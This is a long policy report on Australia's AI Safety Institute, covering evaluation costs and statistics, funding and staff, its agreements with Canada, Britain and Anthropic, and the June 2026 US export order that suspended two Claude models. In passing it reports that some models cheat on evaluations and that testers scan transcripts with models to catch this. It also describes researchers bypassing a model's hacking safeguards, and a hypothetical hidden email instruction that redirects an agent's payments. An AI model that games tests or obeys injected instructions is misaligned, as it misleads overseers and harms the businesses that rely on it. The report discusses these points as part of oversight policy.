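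Small token budgets distort the results of shorter tests too. UK AISI estimates the length of hacking tasks that the leading models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take an expert. When it raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Some tests need far less compute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five sets of tasks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the success rate in expert-level mathematics by almost 12 percentage points. On difficult health questions, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million made almost no difference. If that holds more widely, Australia could test a model's answers about medicines for a small fraction of what a hacking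 test costs.

Testers also have to choose which answer to count. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and counted the best attempt. When they counted the first or last answer instead, scores fell on most of the sets, most of all on the health questions, where models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. Counting the best attempt makes sense for hacking, because an intruder can keep trying until something works, but it is less suited to health questions, since a patient who asks about a drug interaction can't tell which of several answers to believe.

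### What ten attempts can show

Models can behave differently on each attempt, so testers repeat each task. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, as UK AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to establish that. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. The exact interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10. These ranges overlap, so both versions could have had the same true success rate, such as 45 per cent.

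Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is better to compare the results directly as well. If the two versions were equally able and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37 per cent of the time. The change from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence on its own that the later version was stronger. There is other evidence, because the later version also finished UK AISI's second practice network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

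To measure a success rate to within 10 percentage points either way, a tester needs about 96 attempts. The standard approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

where n is the number of attempts, p is the true success rate and m is the margin. The tester does not know p in advance and so assumes 0.5, which requires the most attempts. With a margin of 0.1, n comes to 96. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number, to about 384. A tester who only wanted to know whether the later version was better could manage with fewer. About 42 attempts on each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

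The cost depends heavily on the model. At 100 million tokens each, 96 attempts could use 9.6 billion tokens. UK AISI put the cost of one such attempt at roughly US$85 for Claude Opus 4.6, US$46 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and US$1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. All 96 would therefore cost about US$8,200, US$4,400 and US$114 respectively. The open-weight figures use the developers' advertised prices, and a private Australian installation could cost more.

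Mythos Preview cost much more than Opus. One estimate put a single attempt at US$12,500, or US$1.2 million for 96 attempts. The blogger Crosley points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this estimate assumes every token was billed at the output price of US$125 per million, when input tokens cost US$25 per million. The true figure was probably far lower, because a model on a long task mostly rereads earlier text, which developers often bill at a discount. Even so, a tester could not have budgeted for Mythos Preview from the cost of Opus.

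Even a small institute can afford the computing for one well-run test of most models. Costs grow when the institute tests several risks, repeats everything for each new version and raises the token limit as models improve. Shorter tasks cost less per attempt. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI reports spending an average of about US$10 per attempt on its shorter hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about US$3,600. UK AISI acknowledged that the study's samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

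A precise estimate of a model's success rate is not always worth the cost. A single genuine success proves that the model can take over the practice network, which may be all a government needs to know when deciding whether to warn businesses. Showing that a model probably cannot do so takes many more attempts. If it failed all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, which would be high enough for an attacker with the budget for 20 attempts.

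### Grading the attempts and reading the transcripts

Grading The Last Ones is fairly easy because software can record which of the 32 steps a model has completed, but medical answers are harder to grade. For the health questions, doctors had written marking schemes, and McFadyen and colleagues used another model to apply them. This saves doctors a great deal of time, but people still have to check the automatic marker, especially for questions about Australian prescribing rules that its training may not have covered. Australia has doctors who could do this checking, and they would not need a security clearance.

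The testers then have to find out why a model failed by reading the transcript, a log of the model's instructions, comments and actions. The first version of Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result was poor evidence about its ability to attack the equipment. A model can also fail because it refuses, a tool breaks or the tokens run out. Some models cheat, which can make a score too high.

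Hundreds of long attempts produce too much text for people to read in full, so CAISI uses models to search the transcripts for signs of cheating. These searches can go wrong, so UK AISI advises testers to compare a sample of the results with human judgements, and to use several people when the question is subjective, such as whether an answer was harmful. The work takes patience and some knowledge of the subject. Australia could do it alone whenever it had the transcripts, though they would have gaps if the developer withheld the model's reasoning.

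The final report should state the model version, the access, the tools, the token limit and the number of attempts, because changing any of these could have changed the score. It should also limit its conclusion to what the test measured. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because the practice network had no active defenders and the test had no penalty for setting off alarms. Australia can write such a report without help, but it may need a separate classified version for security agencies, and a developer may have negotiated the right to remove material from the public version.

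### The people and the shared software

Evaluation engineers do much of the daily work. They connect the model to the tasks and the sandbox, and keep everything running through attempts that may use tens of millions of tokens. They need to understand machine learning and ordinary software. They are probably the hardest people for a small public body to hire, because AI companies want them too.

Cyber specialists design the practice networks and recognise when a model has found a route that the designers missed. Biology and chemistry specialists write the questions and judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. They always need a secure place to work, and they need a security clearance when the answer depends on secret research. Australia has good biologists, but fewer of them will know how weapons programmes have failed, which testers often need to know.

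Statisticians decide how many attempts to run and how far to trust the result. This is harder when a test contains many tasks of varying difficulty. In research on 22 AI models, NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, used statistical methods to separate the difficulty of each question from the AI's performance. Australia should be able to supply this statistical skill itself. Security staff vet colleagues, protect dangerous transcripts and keep the sandbox isolated.

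The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted its head of testing to have about five years of rigorous empirical research experience, and would accept a background in fields such as machine learning or psychometrics, the science of designing tests for people. That seems sensible, since working out whether an exam measures reading or just vocabulary raises many of the same problems as testing a model. There is also some expertise outside government beyond the Gradient Institute, since Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy were among the Australian contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

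A new institute can use existing software for some of its work. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free program that runs a model through a set of tasks, gives it tools and records the results. CAISI uses Inspect for its evaluations, so an Australian team that adopted it could exchange tests with both institutes fairly easily. NIST describes a companion program, Inspect Scout, which UK AISI built with Meridian Labs for searching transcripts. Using both programs could save an Australian team many months of engineering. UK AISI has also published *Science of Evaluations*, a collection that includes a procedure for elicitation and methods for checking automatic markers.

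Shared guidance covers less of the work. In July 2026, the international network of government testing institutes published a document on best practice in evaluation (NAAIMES, 2026), but it leaves out how to build an evaluation, interpret the results and test safeguards by attacking them. For tests of AI agents, such as The Last Ones, it refers readers to American guidance instead. An Australian team could install Inspect in an afternoon, but to run a test like The Last Ones it would still need specialists to build the computer network, or a partner willing to share one.

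## November 2025 to July 2026: the Australian institute's money, staff and first tests

On 25 November 2025, a week before it released the National AI Plan, the Australian government announced it would set up its own institute to test AI. *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* (Pollock, 2025) reports that the government wanted the institute to assess new AI capabilities, advise where the law needed updating and be able to "ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed the institute as a way to hold developers accountable, including the overseas developers of many models.

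In February 2026, officials told ministers that the institute had no statutory powers and was "not a compliance or enforcement body". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released their briefing under freedom of information law in *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of internal papers. If a developer refuses to hand over a model or its test results, the institute can only ask again or take the problem to a regulator whose powers might cover it.

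### A branch with four teams

The Australian institute is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. Its four teams pursue three goals: testing models, supporting regulators and shaping AI rules. The Emerging AI Risks team watches for new AI abilities and reports of harm. The Technical AI Safety Evaluation team runs the tests. The AI Risk Advisory team advises agencies and works with outside experts and the intelligence community. The AI Regulatory Engagement team handles requests from regulators and tracks what they do about each risk.

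If the evaluation team found that a new model was unusually good at imitating a bank's fraud department, the engagement team would take the finding to the consumer and financial regulators and record whether they acted. Any guidance for businesses would come from the National AI Centre, because the institute does not advise the public. This arrangement gives regulators one place to go for technical help, which makes sense for a small organisation. But only one of the four teams tests models, so Charlton's description of the institute as "a national testing capability" fits only part of it.

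Ministers can also reorganise a branch without asking Parliament. The blog hey.paris argues that the institute needs a basis in legislation, because its American counterpart depended on executive decisions and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its mission in 2025. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, told senators in June 2026 that Britain and Canada also keep their institutes inside departments. UK AISI has done excellent testing from inside a department, but both it and the Australian institute will last only as long as their governments want them to.

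The Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised the top job at Senior Executive Service Band 1, the most junior of the public service's three executive grades. Kate Conroy, a philosopher and Royal Australian Air Force reservist, took it. The appointment became public in May 2026, when two unnamed sources told ABC News (2026). Senator David Pocock later asked why the government had not announced it. In July, Charlton named a second senior recruit, Paul Salmon, as Safety Science Research Lead. He also said the team included people who had worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind. That is encouraging, since experienced evaluators are scarce, but he did not say how many there were.

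### A$29.8 million over four years

The government allocated the institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Both figures are in the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, a table the department gave the Senate. Some reports give A$29.9 million or A$29.4 million for what appears to be the same money.

Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that A$3.5 million of this was for the financial year that ended in June 2026. That leaves about A$8.8 million a year for the next three years, so the ongoing funding would be slightly lower even before inflation. Reports in mid-July still gave the original budget, although participants at that month's AI Safety Forum in Sydney strongly supported proposals for a much larger one.

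Ayres told senators that the institute was recruiting more staff, but neither the report of his evidence nor Charlton's speech a month later gives a headcount. The budget suggests a rough upper limit. If each position cost A$250,000 a year with overheads, A$7.9 million would pay for about 30 people across the four teams and leave nothing for computing. The true cost per person could be quite different, especially if the institute tries to match what AI companies pay.

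The table compares this budget with three others, in Australian dollars. Dudley-Nicholson and Weatherall (2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*) published the overseas figures within about six weeks of each other. The last column uses round population figures.

| Institute | Reported budget | Average per year | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | A$7.5 million | 27 cents |
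| Canada | A$50 million over five years | A$10 million | 24 cents |
| Singapore | A$11 million a year | A$11 million | A$1.80 |
| United Kingdom | A$120 million a year | A$120 million | A$1.70 |

Weatherall also gives a British figure of about A$460 million from the 2025 spending review, which would be nearly four years of funding at the rate in the table. Neither she nor Dudley-Nicholson gives a budget for Japan or South Korea, which also belong to the international network of institutes.

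Australia spends about as much per resident as Canada, so its effort is not unusually small for a country that hosts none of the leading American developers. But total spending is a better guide to what an institute can do, because a hacking test costs as much to run in Canberra as in London. Britain's total is 16 times Australia's. EIN Presswire put UK AISI's budget at £66 million a year and said it pays for more than 100 technical staff.

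Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, argues in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that UK AISI gets new models early because of its funding, and that Australia had no chance to test Anthropic's Mythos. She wants the Australian institute to receive A$100 million a year.

Money is probably only part of the explanation. UK AISI opened in November 2023, had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and is in the same city as Google DeepMind's headquarters. Developers have reason to give early access to testers who have already found faults in their products. If Australia's institute had received Chaney's A$100 million in April 2026, it would still have had no such record, and a developer might reasonably have asked what it would do with an unreleased model. A larger budget could help build that record over several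 years by paying for people to find faults.

### The survey of specialists

The most quoted estimate of the institute's funding needs comes from Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that polled 139 professionals late in 2025 and published the results in January 2026. According to the blog Failure First, 77 per cent of respondents recommended a budget of at least A$25 million a year, and more than half suggested over A$50 million. The institute gets less than a third of the lower amount.

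If Good Ancestors had drawn the 139 people at random from everyone in the field, the margin of error on the 77 per cent would be about 7 percentage points either way. How it chose them matters more, but Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) does not explain how the charity found them or how many people it invited. It describes them as professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy.

Good Ancestors describes its work as advocacy and puts about 80 per cent of its effort into AI safety. It asked the Treasury for an institute in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025), almost a year before the survey. People who already know the charity and share its concerns are the most likely to answer its questions.

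Specialists could favour a larger budget for other reasons too. Some might hope to work at the institute or win research contracts from it. Many probably chose the field because they think the dangers are severe, and anyone who expects AI to help terrorists make weapons will find A$25 million cheap. The question, as reported, also did not ask them to take the money from other spending, as a treasurer would have to. Their figure could still be right, since they know what tests cost, but it is best read as the view of informed supporters.

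The answers about working at the institute are more useful, since respondents know best which jobs they would accept. More than half told Good Ancestors that funding below A$10 million a year would put them off. The institute's average annual funding is below that in every period for which the government has published figures. Ninety per cent regarded an overly bureaucratic culture as a deal breaker, and the department planned to recruit under ordinary public service procedures. But people do not always act on such answers, and the institute did hire from UK AISI and Google DeepMind.

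About 58 per cent of respondents wanted the institute to cover both catastrophic risks and everyday harms such as bias and loss of privacy, 31 per cent wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks, and 11 per cent preferred everyday harms alone. Merchant, by contrast, would limit the institute to national security work. The government chose a remit close to the one most respondents wanted, but gave the institute less than a third of the minimum budget that most of them recommended.

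### What the institute had done by July 2026

The department planned to have its own frontier testing running by 30 April 2026. Its plan listed several possible causes of delay, including too few applicants and the time needed to buy computer systems. On 25 May the department still described the institute as "currently being established".

In July, Charlton announced that the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners and had begun "in its first month of operations". He did not say which month that was. If he meant April, the department kept to its schedule, but if he meant June, testing started at least a month late.

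The larger problem is that nobody outside government can judge the tests. Charlton did not name a model, give a result, or explain what access the testers had or which partners were involved, although Australia's AI Safety Institute lists the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO as technical partners on its website. "Testing frontier models" could mean anything from putting a set of standard questions to a public chatbot, which would take a competent engineer an afternoon, to a long hacking test with the safeguards off. The government could disclose the model's name and the type of test without helping an attacker, though there may be good security reasons to withhold results.

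The joint exercises with other countries on languages and AI agents produced published results in 2025, before the institute existed, so they cannot be evidence of what it has achieved.

The institute also has two research projects under way. One, with the Gradient Institute, studies what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations deal with each other. For example, a café's agent might order milk from a supplier's agent that has just read an email containing a hidden instruction to give customers a new bank account number. The café's agent would then send its payment to a thief. Each business may have tested its own agent carefully, but neither can see the whole chain of messages.

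The researchers are studying how malicious instructions and ordinary errors spread through such networks, and are developing a framework for understanding the risks. This is a sensible choice for a small institute because researchers can build experimental networks from models that anyone can use, without waiting for a developer to grant special access. Most developers also test their own models one at a time and may have less reason to study how their agents interact with a competitor's.

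CSIRO leads the second project, with support from the institute and British partners. The project studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and asks how humans can check the work of very capable systems when there is too much of it to read. For example, a model might take one night to rewrite the software that calculates welfare payments, while the officials responsible would need months to check the changes line by line. There were no results to assess in July 2026, but Charlton expected them later that year.

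When the government announced the institute, Ayres promised that it would "operate with transparency, responsiveness and technical rigour". By July it had been working for only a few months, too short a time to expect much published research. Australians would still have learned more about the institute's abilities from a report on one model than from a minister's speech.

### The agreements with Canada and Britain

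The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is dated 5 March, but Charlton dated it and the other agreement with a partner institute to May 2026.

Under clause 2 of the Canadian memorandum, cooperation "may include" exchanging information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations, and joint research on testing and safeguards. It may also include studying AI-generated content such as deepfakes and moving staff between the institutes. The two sides had 180 days to agree on a workplan, so it was due around the start of September.

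The remaining clauses limit the arrangement. Clause 5 does not authorise either side to share security-classified information. If Canadian testers found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent and classified the details, they would need another channel to share them with Australia. Under clause 10, each country pays its own costs and neither expects the other to spend more. Clause 12 makes the arrangement non-binding, and either side can leave with six months' notice.

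These terms are normal for a memorandum between governments, and friendly countries often keep to agreements that no court could enforce. The memorandum's practical value depends on what the Canadians can share, and their institute is only slightly better funded than Australia's. The two institutes can save each other some effort but can't make up for each other's lack of staff.

The British agreement could be much more useful, because UK AISI has far more experience. Ministers signed it in Canberra on 25 May. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: to share information and expertise on AI capabilities, risks and testing, to do joint research, and to support the international network. The UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds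 that the agreement will "open the door to staff exchanges". A few months of an experienced British evaluator's time might be the most valuable part of the deal for a new institute.

Canada got more specific terms from Britain than Australia did. Under the UK Government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, the two countries agreed to use each other's computing resources. UK AISI also agreed to share its priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing for AI researchers, for joint work with the Canadian institute. The published accounts of the Australian agreement do not mention computing.

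They do not mention access to unreleased models either. UK AISI gets these models through its own arrangements with developers and would probably need a developer's permission before letting Australians test one. It might be able to share its conclusions, which would often be enough to decide whether to warn hospitals or banks, but Australian testers would then have to rely on British judgements about which questions to ask.

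### The memorandum with Anthropic

The institute's most direct route to a developer is the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), which Ayres and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed on 1 April. Clause 2.1, which covers the institute, provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" to promote a shared understanding of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. In clause 2.2, Anthropic agrees to explore working with Australian researchers, including on safety.

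The clauses do not promise the institute access to Claude models before release, a version without safeguards, access to the weights, or a warning if something goes wrong. The parties describe the document as a statement of intent without legal effect, and it does not commit either of them to future arrangements. They may make separate agreements on particular subjects, so the institute could still negotiate better terms.

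Anthropic went further in its own announcement, saying it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks with the institute and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". The signed text does not include the word "evaluations". The public commitment has some force, because Anthropic advertises its concern for safety and would be embarrassed to break it. But "joint evaluations" could mean a week with an unreleased model or a shared study of one that has been on sale for months.

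Firmer wording was possible, since in 2024 the American institute signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered access to major new models before release. The American government had much more bargaining power over companies based in its own country, and a voluntary promise of access can lapse when a government or a company changes its mind. Such a promise would still have given the Australian institute something specific to ask for.

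Most of the memorandum covers other matters, including Anthropic's agreement to share data on AI's economic effects, follow the government's expectations for data centres, and look for ways the public service could use its models. The department would therefore be encouraging agencies to use Claude while its own branch tested Claude's safety. The memorandum reduces this conflict of interest by giving Anthropic no advantage in government purchasing, but publishing the institute's tests would do more to reassure people that officials had not softened the results.

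Chaney's complaint about Mythos shows that the agreement changed little at first. Anthropic announced the model in the month it signed the memorandum, and UK AISI tested it but the Australian institute did not. The institute's testing systems, however, were not due to be ready until the end of April.

### More ambition, or better use of existing regulators

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the institute "a critical step" in the week of Charlton's speech, but questioned whether its budget matched its task. She pointed out that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. That comparison is a little unfair, since a developer spends most of its money building models and a tester needs only a small fraction of that amount. Her comparison with Britain is more persuasive, because UK AISI does the same job as the Australian institute.

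Weatherall's main criticism is that testing addresses only part of the problem. Australians already face deepfakes, cloned voices, better scams and chatbots that have isolated teenagers. An institute could spend ten times its budget measuring these harms without preventing any of them. She therefore wants a digital duty of care, a law making online services responsible for reducing harm to their users. She also wants more computing power for public-interest research and help for people who risk missing out on the benefits of AI.

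The government's answer, as in the National AI Plan, is to rely on sector regulators. Charlton argued that they "already understand their sectors" and could apply rules faster, though he accepted that some existing laws would need new powers and tougher enforcement.

Weatherall and Charlton disagree less about everyday harms than the argument about ambition suggests, because a digital duty of care is the kind of stronger sector law Charlton has in mind. Sector regulation is still weak on the frontier risks that took up most of his speech, because a dangerous new ability may fall outside every regulator's powers.

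The government showed signs of recognising this gap. Weatherall mentioned reports of a change in its approach, and later in July the prime minister announced an Office of AI and national AI standards. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests, we must invest* welcomes both but argues that coordination will achieve little without more spending on research, computing and skilled people.

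## June 2026: the United States cuts off access to the strongest models

Australia's memorandum with Anthropic was ten weeks old when Australians lost access to the company's two newest models. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026 (7:21 am Saturday in Sydney), Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models worldwide. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

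Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strict filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organisations use Anthropic's best hacking models to find and repair software flaws.

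### What the letter ordered

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence from his department, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The order applied "until further notice". The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

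American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered an Australian engineer on a work visa in Seattle as well as one in Sydney, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order did not apply to US citizens and lawful residents.

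Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets his department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and an export-control expert told reporters that the department had never used that power. The other power, in the department's regulations, lets it require a licence when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, which include China and Russia but not Australia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found no precedent for using such grounds to restrict every foreigner.

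The department can send this kind of order privately to a single company, and it takes effect at once. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and had not needed to. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but nobody responsible for America's alliances had to approve this letter, which would cut off US allies.

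It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights stay on the provider's computers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

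The government could argue that access might give away some of the technology, because a foreign company can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the export rules let companies share finished software with foreigners in the United States, even though a patient expert could work backwards from it to the original code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more generous to the government and suggests that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later. An order of doubtful legality can still cut off access if the company complies within hours and a court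 takes months to rule.

### The disagreement over the danger

The government acted after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, treated this as a grave danger and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

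Anthropic considered the method narrow and the flaws minor. It later tested whether eight other models could produce the one exploit demonstration, and all eight did, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. Anthropic had a large financial stake in that result, but if it is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little, because they could have downloaded Kimi instead.

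Kessler told Congress that the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risks, and that CAISI, the American testing body, did that kind of work. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the letter gave no details of the security concern.

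Officials in Canberra were badly placed to judge who was right. Britain had some evidence of its own because UK AISI had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the release, although British testers later faced restrictions too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and UK AISI among the pre-release testers but does not mention the Australian institute.

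### Why Americans lost access too

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic announced on 12 June that it had to disable both models for "all our customers" to comply. On 30 June the company explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Every other Claude model stayed available. Some reports describe the event as a ban on foreigners and others as a shutdown for everyone.

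An online provider can usually tell roughly where its users are from their internet addresses and credit card billing addresses, but neither shows citizenship. If Anthropic had blocked everyone outside the United States, it would have cut off an American nurse working in Brisbane, whom the order allowed to use the models, and failed to block an Australian engineer in Seattle.

Business customers make the problem harder. When a doctor at a Sydney hospital asks for a discharge letter, the request reaches the model through the software company's account, and Anthropic may never learn who the doctor is. The software company would have to check the passport of every doctor who used its product, and Anthropic would have to trust the results. Anthropic had only an evening to set up a system that the industry could perhaps build in a year.

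The shutdown also cut off American companies, which probably helped Australia because their security specialists pressed Lutnick to lift the restrictions. An open letter to him had more than 80 signatures, some from Nvidia and Adobe, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. If a provider could check nationality quickly, Americans would keep their access under a similar order and have much less reason to complain.

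### How access came back

The two models returned at different times, and American organisations got Mythos 5 first.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with wider access still under negotiation the day before |

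On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. A list attached to his letter named the organisations, which Anthropic described as American bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The permission included their foreign employees, so an Australian working for an approved American company could use Mythos 5 while agencies in Canberra still had no access.

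Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

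Anthropic also promised US agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It offered staff to work beside the agencies' evaluators and a large allocation of computing power. The Australian institute's memorandum contains no commitments as specific as these.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped harmless requests more often during routine programming. Fable 5 passed the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A Melbourne software firm that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have needed to test it again in July. Customers who used the model through AWS, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer to regain access.

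The US government restricted a rival model without an export order. On the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called the process less than optimal. From Australia, such a request would look like a late release, and there would be no order to challenge.

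### What Australia lost

Researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia lost the models without warning, according to *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* (Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, 2026). *A/NZ's Anthropic sovereignty wake-up call* (Wright, 2026) reported that company technology teams lost tools they had planned to use. In *The Fable 5 ban lesson is to diversify*, Lai (2026) describes businesses that had begun building on Fable 5 and woke up to an error message. Lai runs AI companies and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the description is plausible.

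The practical harm was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, hardly enough time for a hospital to approve it, let alone depend on it. Most users could go back to the Claude model they had been using the week before. An order covering every Claude model would have done more harm, for example to a clinic that had already replaced its typists with Claude.

The loss may have mattered more to people defending computer networks. Australia had been late to get access to this group of models. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and gave access to the US government and a handful of mostly American firms, as Merchant notes. In early June, the company expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200, across more than 15 countries, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new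 partners*.

The Australian Signals Directorate welcomed the expansion, which it said included the Australian government and Australian companies, in a statement quoted in Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release*. Cyber Daily reported that Anthropic had already briefed the Treasury and the Reserve Bank about Mythos. Neither Anthropic nor the directorate appears to have named the Australian recipients, based on Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia’s cyber defenders* and the other reports. It is therefore uncertain whether the directorate had its own access, and there is no public evidence that it negotiated terms.

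Many of the new partners were companies or non-profit groups that maintain widely used software. An Australian hospital could benefit without using Mythos itself if the American company that writes its records system used the model to find and fix a flaw. This indirect protection depends less on Australia's own access, but it means someone else decides what to fix.

It is also unclear how much of this access Australia lost on 12 June. The order named Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so partners using Mythos Preview should have been able to continue. Yet Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union lost the Mythos access Anthropic had offered it only days earlier, though that offer may have been for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's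 Mythos* (2026) also describes allies whose cyber capabilities suffered, but does not identify which Australians, if any, were among them.

### Bargaining for access

The cut-off sharpened an older argument about how Australia should secure its supply of AI models. Merchant, in her August report for the United States Studies Centre, accepts that Australia will depend on American models and wants it to bargain hard over the terms, an approach she calls managed dependence. Australia would seek models as capable as those Americans use at home, and reliable computing inside Australia for sensitive work.

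She would pursue these aims through agreements with the US government, AI companies and cloud companies. Australia would complete a Technology Prosperity Deal, a cooperation agreement it and the United States committed to in October 2025, and use it to win an exemption from US export controls on frontier models. AUKUS, the defence pact with Britain and the United States, provides a precedent. Under it, Washington accepted Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and allowed some defence trade without licences. Australia would also seek prompt releases from the AI companies and equal treatment for Australian customers. It would offer the cloud companies planning approvals and grid connections in return for commitments on capacity, continuity and price. The government could use the same approvals to seek access for evaluators.

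An exemption for Australians would not have kept Fable 5 running on 13 June, because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners and would have had just as much trouble identifying Australians. The exemption might have helped on 26 June, when Lutnick approved organisations by name, because a provider can apply such a list without checking each user's nationality. Australia would therefore do better to secure places on such a list in advance for particular bodies, such as the Australian Signals Directorate and the companies that maintain hospital software, than to rely on a promise covering all 28 million or so Australians. Chatham House reports that countries had tried to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7, but Australia is not a member.

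Agreements with AI companies would have helped even less. Britain has memorandums with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but its users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. An American company cannot promise a foreign government that it will disobey American law. Such an agreement can, however, discourage the company from making Australians wait for a new model or charging them more for it. Merchant expects both problems to grow as computing becomes scarcer, and she may well be right.

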